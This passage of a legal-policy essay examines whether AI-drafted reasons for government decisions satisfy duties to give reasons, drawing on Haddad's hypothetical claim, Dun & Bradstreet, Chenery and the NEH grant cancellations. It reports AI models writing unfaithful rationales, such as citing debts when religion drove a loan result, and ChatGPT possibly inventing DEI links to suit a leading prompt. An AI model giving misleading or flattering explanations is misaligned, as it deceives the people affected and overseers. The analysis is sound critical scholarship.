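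In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, the law professor Coglianese quotes the usual list of ways an agency can fail this test. It fails if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", if its explanation contradicts the evidence, or if the explanation is too implausible to attribute to a difference of opinion or to expertise.

Haddad's letter connects a fact to a choice. The rule requires reasonable steps, he didn't ask for a transfer, and so he loses. But it doesn't address an important aspect of the problem, which is whether asking would have achieved anything. He could still lose, because *State Farm* also allows courts to uphold a badly explained decision if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached it. If the transcript shows that the referee questioned him closely about the supervisor's announcement, a judge might conclude that the referee had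 considered the point and rejected it.

### United Kingdom: the issues in dispute

British law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes require them for many kinds of decision, including planning appeals. *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004) concerned a 62-year-old Romany woman who had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on her own land in the green belt, without planning permission. A planning inspector let her stay, mainly because she was a gypsy, she had no other site to go to, and her health had become much worse. The Court of Appeal thought that hardship could not override green belt policy without "a much fuller analysis". The House of Lords disagreed and allowed her appeal.

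Lord Brown's summary of the law in that case is still the usual starting point. Reasons must be "intelligible and adequate", as Estates Gazette quotes him, and must show what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief. Lord Brown repeated an earlier judge's remark that an inspector "is not writing an examination paper", and that people who took part in the hearing don't need every argument restated.

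The letter probably fails this test because it gives no conclusion on whether Haddad needed to ask for a transfer, which was the point in dispute. Nobody disputed that he hadn't asked for one.

Haddad would also have to show that the gap had substantially harmed his interests. Lord Brown quoted at length from an earlier planning case in which Lord Bridge gave examples of such harm. The reasons might leave real doubt about whether the decision was lawful, or leave a refused developer unable to judge whether a different application would succeed. Haddad could show real doubt about lawfulness. He can't tell from the letter whether the referee disbelieved him about the announcement, or believed him but thought he had to ask anyway. If she disbelieved him, a colleague's statement might help. Otherwise, he needs a lawyer to argue about the rule.

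The same earlier case, *Save Britain's Heritage v Number 1 Poultry Ltd*, distinguishes improper, unintelligible and inadequate reasons. Improper reasons reveal some other flaw that a court can act on, and unintelligible ones count as no reasons at all. Lord Bridge found only inadequacy difficult to judge. Language models rarely write unintelligible letters, so disputes about their drafts are likely to be about whether the reasons are adequate.

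The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds protections for significant decisions that involve no meaningful human involvement. *Decision making machines?*, by the barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026), lists four: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, a right to ask for human intervention and a right to contest the outcome. These could help Haddad reach someone who would listen to his argument about the day shift. They would do less to improve the letter, because information about a decision can be much less detailed than the reasons for it. The authority would also point out that a referee had signed, and Haddad would have to show that her involvement wasn't meaningful.

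### Canada: an answer to the person affected

*Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. The registrar of citizenship had cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the decision was unreasonable because the registrar had not justified reading the exception so broadly, given strong arguments that it covered only people with diplomatic privileges.

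Under *Vavilov*, reasons must meaningfully address the central points the person raised. They must also reflect what is at stake, so an authority that takes away someone's citizenship or livelihood must give a fuller explanation than one that refuses something minor. In British planning law, by contrast, Lord Bridge "emphatically" rejected the idea that the standard rises with the importance of the matter, although he accepted that complicated issues need more detail.

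Haddad's letter would fare worst in Canada, because it doesn't answer his central argument and ends his income without acknowledging that loss or his young child. But Canadian courts read reasons together with the record and don't expect a busy office to write like a judge, so two sentences about the day shift might have been enough.

### European Union: enough to check and contest

The EU's duty to state reasons comes from Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Fink and Gentile (2023) explain in *Article 41* that the Charter article covers the EU's own institutions and agencies. When a national authority applies EU law, a general principle of good administration with much the same content binds it instead. The reasons must be clear enough for a court to check whether the decision was lawful, and for the person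 to see whether it is sound and contest it if not. They must also reflect the views the person put forward when the authority heard her, a requirement Haddad's letter would fail.

*Case 2*, a chapter by Zußner and Wang (2026) and colleagues from other countries, applies several legal systems to an invented applicant, Ms Tramp, who wants to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the licence, explaining only that granting it would be contrary to the public interest. Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law in the chapter, thinks the refusal is clearly invalid for lack of reasons. Fink and Gentile reach the same view of a border officer's decision to turn someone away as a "security risk" when the officer can explain it only by citing the system's output.

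Those cases are easy because the authorities gave almost no reasons. If the kiosk authority had asked a language model to write the refusal, Ms Tramp would probably have received a well-written explanation about the width of the pavement and the number of kiosks nearby. She could have understood and contested it, and a court could have checked it against the law. But this would not show whether the reasons it gave had anything to do with the program's negative opinion.

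The national contributors agree that handing over computer code is no substitute for reasons, but they differ on how much else the authority must disclose. In Austria, Ms Tramp must be able to understand the factors behind the refusal. German law requires the authority to explain the system's logic and what determined the result in her case. In France, she can ask for the data used, their sources and the weight the system gave each factor in her situation. The German and French rules come much closer to requiring faithful reasons than Lord Brown's test does.

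### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to information about automated decisions, whether a company or a public authority makes them. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an organisation makes such decisions, Article 15 lets the person affected ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

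The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, named in the judgment only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, the firm gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, contrary to the assessment. Another Austrian court had ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the firm told her nothing more, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that ruling.

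An expert appointed by the referring court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted the firm to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had told her the truth.

The Court of Justice took a different approach in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It held that the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. One way to meet the requirement, the court said, is to show how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is the kind of explanation Joan Pryce needed. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets,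 it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the firm must disclose.

The words "actually applied" are important because they require the explanation to be faithful. The duties to give reasons described so far are mostly about whether a letter deals with the right issues and gives the person something to contest. Ruth Arden's letter about her savings gave a real rule and the correct figure, so it would probably satisfy Lord Brown, but it would not meet the requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet* because the tool had actually applied her address.

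A useful explanation for Haddad might be that the system would have recommended paying him if he had asked for a transfer, provided the authority had tested this claim.

The right has limits that matter in government offices. Haddad would have to ask for the explanation, and he might not think to if his letter already seemed to contain one. The decision must also be solely automated, and a referee signed his. He may still have the right, since the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that referees nearly always follow could count. Mike (2026) would go further than any judgment discussed here and consider several automated steps together, so that a program that flags a claimant and another that then moves her down a queue could jointly trigger Article 22.

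Article 22 also treats governments differently from businesses. An organisation that relies on a contract or on a person's consent must at least let that person speak to a human, give their view and contest the decision. An authority more often relies on a law that permits the automation, and that law must lay down "suitable measures" of its own. The Court tied the right to an explanation closely to the right to contest a decision, so if a national law gave claimants little chance to contest decisions, it would be unclear how much explanation they could demand.

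### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human signs. It applies if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

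The list includes systems that help public authorities assess claims for essential benefits or examine asylum and visa applications. Parona doubts that the list covers a program for kiosk licences. A tool that recommended denying Haddad's benefits would probably be covered, but one that just improved the wording of the referee's own decision probably would not, because the Act exempts systems that only improve work a person has already finished.

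Even where Article 86 applies, an authority might satisfy it by saying very little. It could tell Haddad that a system had analysed the hearing transcript and recommended dismissing his appeal, that a referee had reviewed the recommendation, and that the main element was his failure to ask for a transfer. He would learn that AI was involved, which he might not have known, but not why the system recommended dismissal. A court could require more, because the explanation must be "meaningful", but Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied".

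The date when the right begins is also unclear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, a package of amendments, the Omnibus, came into force and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for those on the Annex III list and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so claimants can argue that the Omnibus did not change its date. Authorities can reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules on classification take effect. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, claimants would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

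### One more sentence

The authority could fix Haddad's letter by adding, "You told us that the day shift was full, but a worker must normally ask before concluding that his employer would refuse."

With that sentence, the letter would probably be adequate under all four duties to give reasons. It would deal with the important aspect of the problem, resolve the disputed issue and respond to Haddad's argument. A Canadian judge might still want some mention of his daughter, which would take one more clause. The letter would also be more useful to Haddad, because he would know that the referee's objection is legal and that a colleague's statement about the announcement won't help him.

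But the referee might never have thought about the day shift. An office can instruct a language model to find the claimant's main arguments and answer each of them, and the model will do so in seconds, whether the decision is a refusal or an approval. It would write the same sentence whether the referee had disbelieved Haddad or had signed the draft without reading it.

Judges decide whether reasons are adequate mainly by comparing the text with the record and the law. If someone brings a case, judges can find an omitted argument or a payslip that the letter contradicts, but the comparison can't show that anyone reasoned as the letter describes. Plausible reasons that fit the file can therefore be legally adequate even if they had no part in the decision, unless the claimant can invoke one of the separate rules against pretext or against reasons invented later.

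Judges could once treat an answer to the main argument as reasonable evidence that the official had thought about it. A drafting tool weakens that inference most in the offices that instruct it best, because there the tool is more likely to answer the argument whether or not the official has considered it.

### When an agency may rely on a tool

Coglianese judges whether reasons are adequate by the evidence behind the decision. He asked ChatGPT whether the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should tighten its limit for ozone in the air. It gave reasons for lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60, drawing on what people had already written about ozone without comparing the effects of different limits. He argues that the agency could not lawfully base a new rule on that answer alone. Officials would still have to review the health evidence, compare alternative limits (including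 the present one) and explain their choice, much as they do now.

He sees no such obstacle to a tool that an agency has validated, meaning tested and shown to do its job properly. A program that performs a specific, repeated task builds up a record, which the agency can compare with real outcomes or human decisions. Officials must still be responsible for the policy. The EPA can't validate a chatbot's answer on ozone this way, because it basically sets one national limit for each pollutant and so has no series of similar answers to score.

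As a warning, he cites a tool that staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used on the Veterans Administration's health contracts. They asked a language model which contracts did not directly support patient care, and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The list apparently included contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend simply following its output.

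The argument about ozone is convincing. It favours AI more for refusals than the comparison with overconfident taxi drivers might suggest, because a benefits office decides thousands of similar claims and can test a tool on them. Whether the task repeats therefore matters more than whether the software is a general language model. An office could give a general model fixed instructions and validate it for one kind of claim.

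The office would also have to decide what to validate. Suppose a tool recommends the right outcome in 97 of 100 test cases but gives the wrong reason in 20 of them. The tool would meet Coglianese's standard, that it should perform as intended, if the office intended only to get outcomes right. But the claimants in those 20 cases would receive misleading letters. An office that sends out the tool's reasons has to validate them separately from its outcomes.

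Coglianese adds that an agency that deliberately chose not to use a tool proven better than its staff would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. That goes too far for refusals in individual cases. An agency might reasonably prefer a referee who can be questioned about Haddad's case to a slightly more accurate tool that can't explain its decisions, though this preference becomes harder to defend as the gap in accuracy grows.

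### Whether the old standards are enough

Some lawyers think the existing rules are adequate for automated decisions. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that automated systems, including those using AI, can be made to comply with the EU's general principles of good administration. The best argument for this position is that a legal explanation differs from a causal one. No court has required an authority to describe the mental process behind a caseworker's decision. The authority had to show how the law applied to the facts, and a person could challenge that explanation whatever the caseworker had actually been thinking. If the same standard applies to a machine's decision, the claimant is no worse off, and the authority can't blame the software for inadequate reasons.

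This argument is right about computer code, which would be as useless to Haddad as a brain scan. It also avoids giving people weaker rights when a human, rather than an AI system, decides badly. But it assumes that a claimant needs only a sound legal ground. Arden had one, and acting on it led to another refusal. The comparison with the brain also leaves out how the law already treats the causes of human decisions. A caseworker who refused claims from Mill Street because she disliked the people who lived there would be acting unlawfully, however good her letters were. Her colleagues might hear her admit it. If an AI tool had the same tendency, its letters would all be adequate, and nobody would have that chance to discover the cause.

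*Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines whether the EU duty to give reasons still works when officials rely on AI to inform their decisions. Fink and Finck call the duty a useful starting point that leaves several things unclear, and find that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then a draft, resolves them. The duty is hardest to meet when a human official bases a decision on an output she can't explain. She can state the legal ground, but if a "security risk" label persuaded her that it applied, she doesn't know why the system assigned that label.

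They published in 2022, and the law has since moved towards their position. *Dun & Bradstreet* gives people a right to a faithful explanation when a decision is solely automated, and Article 86 covers some decisions that humans sign, but there is still a gap between the two. If a referee gives real thought to a model's recommendation and then adopts it, the GDPR right may fall away because she was involved, while Article 86 may entitle Haddad only to a description of the model's role. His claim to know what the model relied on therefore gets weaker as the referee takes more care, even though the recommendation may have shaped how she read the transcript.

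## Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

A letter can pass the courts' tests of adequacy and still describe reasoning that nobody did. Lawyers disagree about whether that is a defect, partly because "reason" has two meanings. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which shows why the decision was right. In Samir Haddad's letter, "You did not ask your employer to move you to the day shift" could be either. To serve as a justification, it only has to be true and legally sufficient, but to serve as an explanation, it must also have played a part in the denial.

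### The case for judging only the text

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) defend the view that reasons are a justification. Their example is a Danish benefit for parents who lose earnings by caring for a seriously ill child at home. A municipality refuses one parent because it doesn't consider the illness "serious, chronic or long-term". They argue that the refusal letter should name the legal provision, the important facts and the main considerations that connect them. The parent can then reply that the official overlooked a doctor's note, or that a similar illness has qualified before.

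They also answer the worry that officials will sign whatever the machine drafts. They say this does harm only if the drafts are legally worse than what officials would have written alone. They compare the official to a professional translator who starts with Google Translate. The client cares whether the finished translation is good, and Google's secrecy about its algorithm doesn't make it worse. The authority remains responsible for the decision whoever drafted it, and the parent can question it in ordinary language. They think that also requiring a description of the software's calculations would keep useful tools out of public offices without giving her any further grounds to challenge the decision.

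The comparison with translation works only for errors that a reader can find in the text. Someone who knows both languages can check a translation against the original, and a correct sentence is correct however the translator arrived at it. But a decision can rest on an unlawful ground, such as Ruth Arden's street, even when the letter explaining it matches the file and the rules.

### Mixing machine drafts with human ones

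Olsen and colleagues propose safeguards so that authorities don't have to take the quality of machine drafts on trust. In one, an office randomly assigns 80% of its cases to the tool for drafting and 20% to caseworkers. A caseworker finalises and signs every decision, and the office retrains the tool on all of them. Without the human drafts, the tool would increasingly learn from its own output and might, for example, keep treating an illness as short-term after officials had changed their view.

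Their other proposal is an "administrative Turing test". Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine could count as thinking if a questioner couldn't tell its written answers from a person's. In the administrative version, for perhaps 10% of cases, a caseworker and the tool each draft a decision on the same file. Another official, who doesn't know who wrote which, finalises the decision using the more convincing draft. The tool then learns from the result.

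The official doesn't know which draft came from the tool, so she can't favor or reject a draft because a machine wrote it. The test would also reveal disagreements. If a caseworker approved Arden's application and the tool refused it, someone would have to find out why. But an office with 10,000 applications a year, 50 of them from Mill Street, would produce two drafts for only about five of those 50. The 80/20 split would send about ten of the 50 to caseworkers, so the office could compare refusal rates, but only if it thought to compare streets.

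The test is much weaker when both drafts reach the same result. If both refuse Arden over her savings, the official will choose the one that reads better, and the tool will learn to write letters that convince officials. This process doesn't reward it for stating the real reasons for its recommendation.

In *Thoughts on the Black Box*, Slosser (2022) thinks the test suits decisions made on paper in large numbers of similar cases, but is less sure about harder ones. He adds that people may distrust a machine's explanation even if it is word for word what an official would have written. He also concedes that using today's human standard could discourage authorities from giving fuller explanations. That is a serious concession, because he describes the usual refusal as standard text with a vague statement that the applicant didn't meet the criteria, and a tool could match that standard while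 telling the applicant almost nothing.

### People make up reasons too

The comparison with officials has some support from psychology, because people often don't know why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

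Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed volunteers pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch. They explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

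Those explanations resemble the ones a language model writes when someone tells it the outcome and asks for a justification. They make it harder to argue that a referee's sincere account of her reasons must be faithful while a model's can't be. But neither experiment involved officials. People can choose stockings without having reasons first, and the volunteers had no legal test to apply. Officials do have one, and writing out how it applies can change their decision. The studies show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often officials are.

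Even if officials are often wrong about their reasons, the real basis of a decision may still matter. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that jurors usually give no reasons, and that the law restrains their judgement in other ways, such as making them deliberate together. If officials' reasons are unreliable, their decisions need other checks too, and that unreliability is a poor argument for exempting an AI tool from checks.

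### Must a person have done the thinking?

Pasquale objects to machine-written reasons even if they are well written. He thinks holding officials to account means having them explain how the facts connect to what they did, and that in many cases a human should give this explanation in reply to the applicant's arguments. He says a model differs from a law clerk drafting for a judge because the clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, whereas the model predicts words. He also expects a legal opinion to reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case.

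Emotional engagement seems too much to require. A referee may feel very little about her fortieth claim of the week and still decide it correctly. Pasquale's concern about disputed facts is stronger. He cites experts who warn that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the unemployment referee's. That restraint makes sense if the referee has weighed the evidence herself. But if she merely signs a model's finding that Haddad was lying about the day shift, the court will defer to a judgement no official made.

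Australian law sometimes requires officials to consider the issues themselves. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), Aboriginal women had asked the government to protect an area near Hindmarsh Island in South Australia from a planned bridge. They could not reveal some of their beliefs about the area to men. The minister, Robert Tickner, had a statutory duty to consider the representations he received, but he relied on a summary of the confidential ones instead of reading them. The Federal Court held that his ban on the bridge was invalid. Pasquale quotes Justice Burchett as saying that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues" and could not simply rely on other people's assessment. Justice Kiefel agreed that "a mere summary" was not enough.

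Burchett allowed the minister to have help finding out what the material contained. An official under the same duty could therefore use a model to find the page where an asylum claimant describes a second arrest, but she would have to know what he said there and weigh it herself. If she read only a summary, even a perfect one, she would breach the duty. Once she had considered the case, though, a model could write the whole letter, because *Tickner* concerns how she reached her decision, not who wrote the text.

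This is a demanding rule for a busy office. Pasquale accepts that a minister can't read everything, and mentions an immigration case with more than 700 pages of submissions. He thinks the minister should still consider the core arguments personally. If there are too many cases for that, he suggests appointing more ministers or having Parliament let other people decide. Either would cost money, and applicants might wait longer in the meantime.

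The rule is also hard to enforce, because a signature looks the same whether or not the official has thought about the case. Pasquale discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's proposal for "thoughtfulness audits", which Samaha himself doubts. Auditors would have to define rubber-stamping and then prove it, and the people who want such audits often lack the power to order them.

### A computer-generated letter that nobody had decided to send

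Requiring human thought can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter telling a taxpayer that he could settle his debt, including interest, by paying a lump sum before a certain date. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

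Two of the three Federal Court judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a conclusion reached by a person and some outward sign of it, and that the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to how authorities now make decisions, and that an authority should not be able to disown something it had presented as a decision.

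If a court applied the majority's rule to benefits, and a referee signed an approval without thinking, the claimant might have no decision to rely on. If she signed a refusal in the same way, the claimant might have to complain that the authority had never decided his claim, instead of challenging the refusal. Kerr's approach seems fairer because the authority would be bound by the letter it sent, and the recipient could still complain that nobody had considered his case.

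### Reasons supplied too late

Courts have other rules that require them to look beyond the text of a decision, including one about when the reasons were given. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Securities and Exchange Commission had prevented a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, because it believed earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court found that they didn't. The commission's experience in regulating companies might have supported the order, but the Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the commission hadn't relied on at the time.

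Under this rule, a model's rationale counts only if the agency adopted it as a ground when it made the decision. If Haddad sued over the missing answer about the day shift, a federal agency in the same position couldn't repair the decision with a paragraph it generated after the suit. The rule has become more important because agencies can now use a model to write such repairs with almost no effort. But the rule mainly concerns timing, so a rationale that the model wrote a minute before the referee signed would normally pass. An agency that loses can also decide again. The commission did so, reached the same result with new reasons, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

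English courts apply a similar rule. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the council had refused to house a man who said that harassment had driven his family out of Greece. The council wrote that it would have been reasonable for him to stay there. In court, the housing officer gave a different reason, that he hadn't believed the story of harassment. The Court of Appeal set the decision aside, holding that an authority could clarify its reasons, or occasionally correct them, but could not replace them with different ones.

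The reason the housing officer offered the court may well have been his real one. *Ermakov* therefore doesn't guarantee that a court will hear the truth, but it gives officials a strong motive to read a generated draft before signing it. If Haddad's referee didn't believe him about the announcement but signed a letter that relied only on the legal rule, she couldn't save the decision later by saying she hadn't believed him.

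### Contrived reasons and the actual path of reasoning

The US Supreme Court went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question long before the department requested it, and that his staff had looked for a department to make the request. The Court thought the evidence could have supported asking the question, but found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back.

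This is difficult to reconcile with the view that a justification only has to be sufficient. The Court wanted "genuine justifications for important decisions", but it also kept inquiries into officials' motives rare. Judges normally need a strong showing of bad faith before they examine an official's motives, and an official may have additional reasons that he doesn't state.

If a referee had decided to deny Haddad's claim because of his nationality and asked a model for a respectable reason, the model's rationale would be contrived. The rule against pretext is harder to apply when an honest referee relies on a draft that misstates the model's reasons, because the rule assumes that someone knows the real reason and is hiding it. In the loan experiments, for example, a model sometimes cited an applicant's debts when only his religion had changed. An official who believed that rationale and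 signed it would not have contrived anything.

In *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013), the High Court of Australia required something closer to a faithful explanation. A statute required a panel of doctors to give reasons for its opinion on a worker's injury. The Court held that the doctors had to explain "the actual path of reasoning" to their opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether they had made a legal error. They did not have to explain why they hadn't reached a different opinion.

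If Haddad's referee read the model's recommendation first and found nothing in the transcript to change her mind, her actual path of reasoning began with the recommendation. Under a duty like the one in *Wingfoot*, she should say so. Even a sound legal argument would not satisfy that duty if a model reconstructed it from the transcript afterwards. In practice, a court usually learns how she reasoned from her statement of reasons, so it would accept a good reconstruction unless other evidence contradicted it.

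### The cancelled humanities grants

Such evidence emerged in a dispute over the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. Her opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* traces the reasons from a chatbot to the letters that grantees received.

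President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated recent grants by how closely they related to DEI. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over the review. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the staff had not linked to DEI and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI for the model, and neither man read the grant applications.

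ChatGPT applied the DEI label to a study of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. It also applied the label to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. Its stated reason was that the project would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black citizens after the Civil War, got the label too, and the stated reason was that the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

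ChatGPT gave different answers for two projects about veterans. It linked discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences to DEI because they would recognise those veterans' contributions. It found no such link for a war literature programme for veterans and others in West Texas because the programme "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways, so this was not a clean counterfactual test, but the distinction is plain in the one-line rationales.

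McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had invented connections to diversity because Fox's repeated question suggested he wanted them. That is possible, but nobody tested it. The words "at all" in the prompt could account for many of the answers, since almost any project about history or culture has some connection to diversity.

Fox copied the rationales word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, didn't know that ChatGPT had written them. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale made clear that they had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon found that they had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because of this DEI classification. She also found that they had treated grants as suspect because the Biden administration had awarded them.

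The grantees saw none of these rationales. They received nearly identical letters under McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed in. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the NEH was redirecting its money to support the President's agenda. It also said that the grant failed to comply with its terms, but nothing in the record supported this, and the cancellations did not rest on any such finding about individual recipients. The letters did not mention the reason that had decided most of the cases.

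At first, the government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record. None of them mentioned AI or the keyword searches that Fox had also used. McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and it produced about 3,700 further documents. She held that the record must include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. By that definition, the record includes a prompt and the model's answer if an official used them to decide.

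### Whose reasons were they?

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and that Fox had used its answers only to bring out the "context" of each grant. McMahon compared this to a comedy character's excuse that the devil made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with a DEI rationale, and Fox testified that he agreed with some of the rationales, including the one about the Colfax Massacre.

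McMahon held that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them in its official actions. This makes the government responsible for the classifications, but it doesn't mean that anyone at DOGE had done the reasoning. Fox's failure to check the rationales made it easier to hold the government responsible for them, while under *Tickner* the same failure would count against the decision because he hadn't applied his own mind.

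McMahon didn't decide whether AI-written reasons satisfy the duty to give reasons. She based her ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority over the grants, and she declined to hear the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The judge permanently barred the government from cancelling the grants and ordered it to withdraw the termination letters, but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. It was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal, and WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) carried no comment from the White House or the Justice Department. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) discussed the ruling eight weeks later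 without mentioning an appeal. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, so it may still have had time.

### What polished reasons might have hidden

Ascher thinks the exchange with ChatGPT was so candid that it made the government's discriminatory motive clear, and says such a "smoking gun" is extremely rare in constitutional cases. One rationale was simply that a book "explores a Black-led project". This was such useful evidence because no court would accept it as a good reason to cancel a grant.

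Suppose Fox had used the same question to choose the grants and then asked a model for 300 words on each project's scholarly weaknesses. The NEH could have sent out 1,057 individual assessments, each with accurate details from the project description. A historian who received one would probably have defended her methods and sources. She would have had less reason to suspect that the real reason was her project's subject, or to ask for the spreadsheet that proved it. A blind comparison of drafts wouldn't have helped her either, because the official would have compared the assessments without seeing how Fox chose the grants.

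Olsen and colleagues could reply that the actual letters were inadequate even as justifications, since they were nearly identical and contained nothing specific to any project. A court might have rejected them without knowing about ChatGPT. But an agency that loses because its reasons were inadequate can usually decide again and write better ones. McMahon could bar the cancellations permanently because she knew what they were based on. An adequate justification may be enough for most letters, but it can't be the only test when the law forbids some grounds altogether.

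An authority that wants its reasons to withstand this kind of scrutiny should keep the prompts and first outputs as well as the finished letters. But after the NEH case, a cautious official might prefer to keep fewer records. The scholarly associations that sued also accused McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh of failing to preserve messages they had sent on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. McMahon assumed for the sake of argument that messages had been lost but imposed no penalty, partly because the associations had already won with emails, spreadsheets and testimony. Grantees who had only the polished assessments would have had much less evidence.

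## Whether the official who signs will catch the errors

Michael McDonald's name was on the letters that cancelled the humanities grants, but he didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales behind them. Authorities that use AI usually promise that an official will read the tool's work, correct it and take responsibility for it. Canada's immigration department gave Kémy Adé that assurance in the same letter that wrongly credited her with an electrical worker's duties. How reliable the assurance is depends on how many errors the official finds, and on whether the official has the time and material to find them.

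### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment department plans to have referees review rulings drafted by AI. Under the plan, the referee holds the hearing by Zoom, and software transcribes it. The AI tool then drafts a ruling from the transcript and the case documents, using relevant law and earlier appeals retrieved from a database. If the referee revises the draft instead of signing it, the department investigates the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

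The state approved the contract with Google in August 2024. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described the tool as if referees were already using it, which seems to have been premature. In early 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department planned to start "in the coming weeks". In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said staff had fixed both problems. It isn't clear whether referees have started using the tool since then.

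The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, in at least 90% of cases, though the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At exactly 90%, the tool would get 100 of every 1,000 appeals wrong, and claimants would depend on referees to notice. The other 900 drafts could still give bad reasons for the right result, because the requirement covers only the decision.

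### What a referee can read in five minutes

The department has used "five minutes" to mean different things. The cut from three hours to five minutes promised in 2024 counted only the time the tool needed to issue a ruling, The Nevada Independent reported. A year later the department's technology administrator, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the tool needed two minutes and the referee could spend another three to five checking. By 2026 a spokesperson put the human review at 10 to 30 minutes. Some appeals take only ten minutes without AI, so the tool might save no time on those.

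A rough calculation shows how much the length of the review matters. Suppose a half-hour hearing produces a 4,500-word transcript. The draft ruling is 600 words long, and the referee reads 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult.
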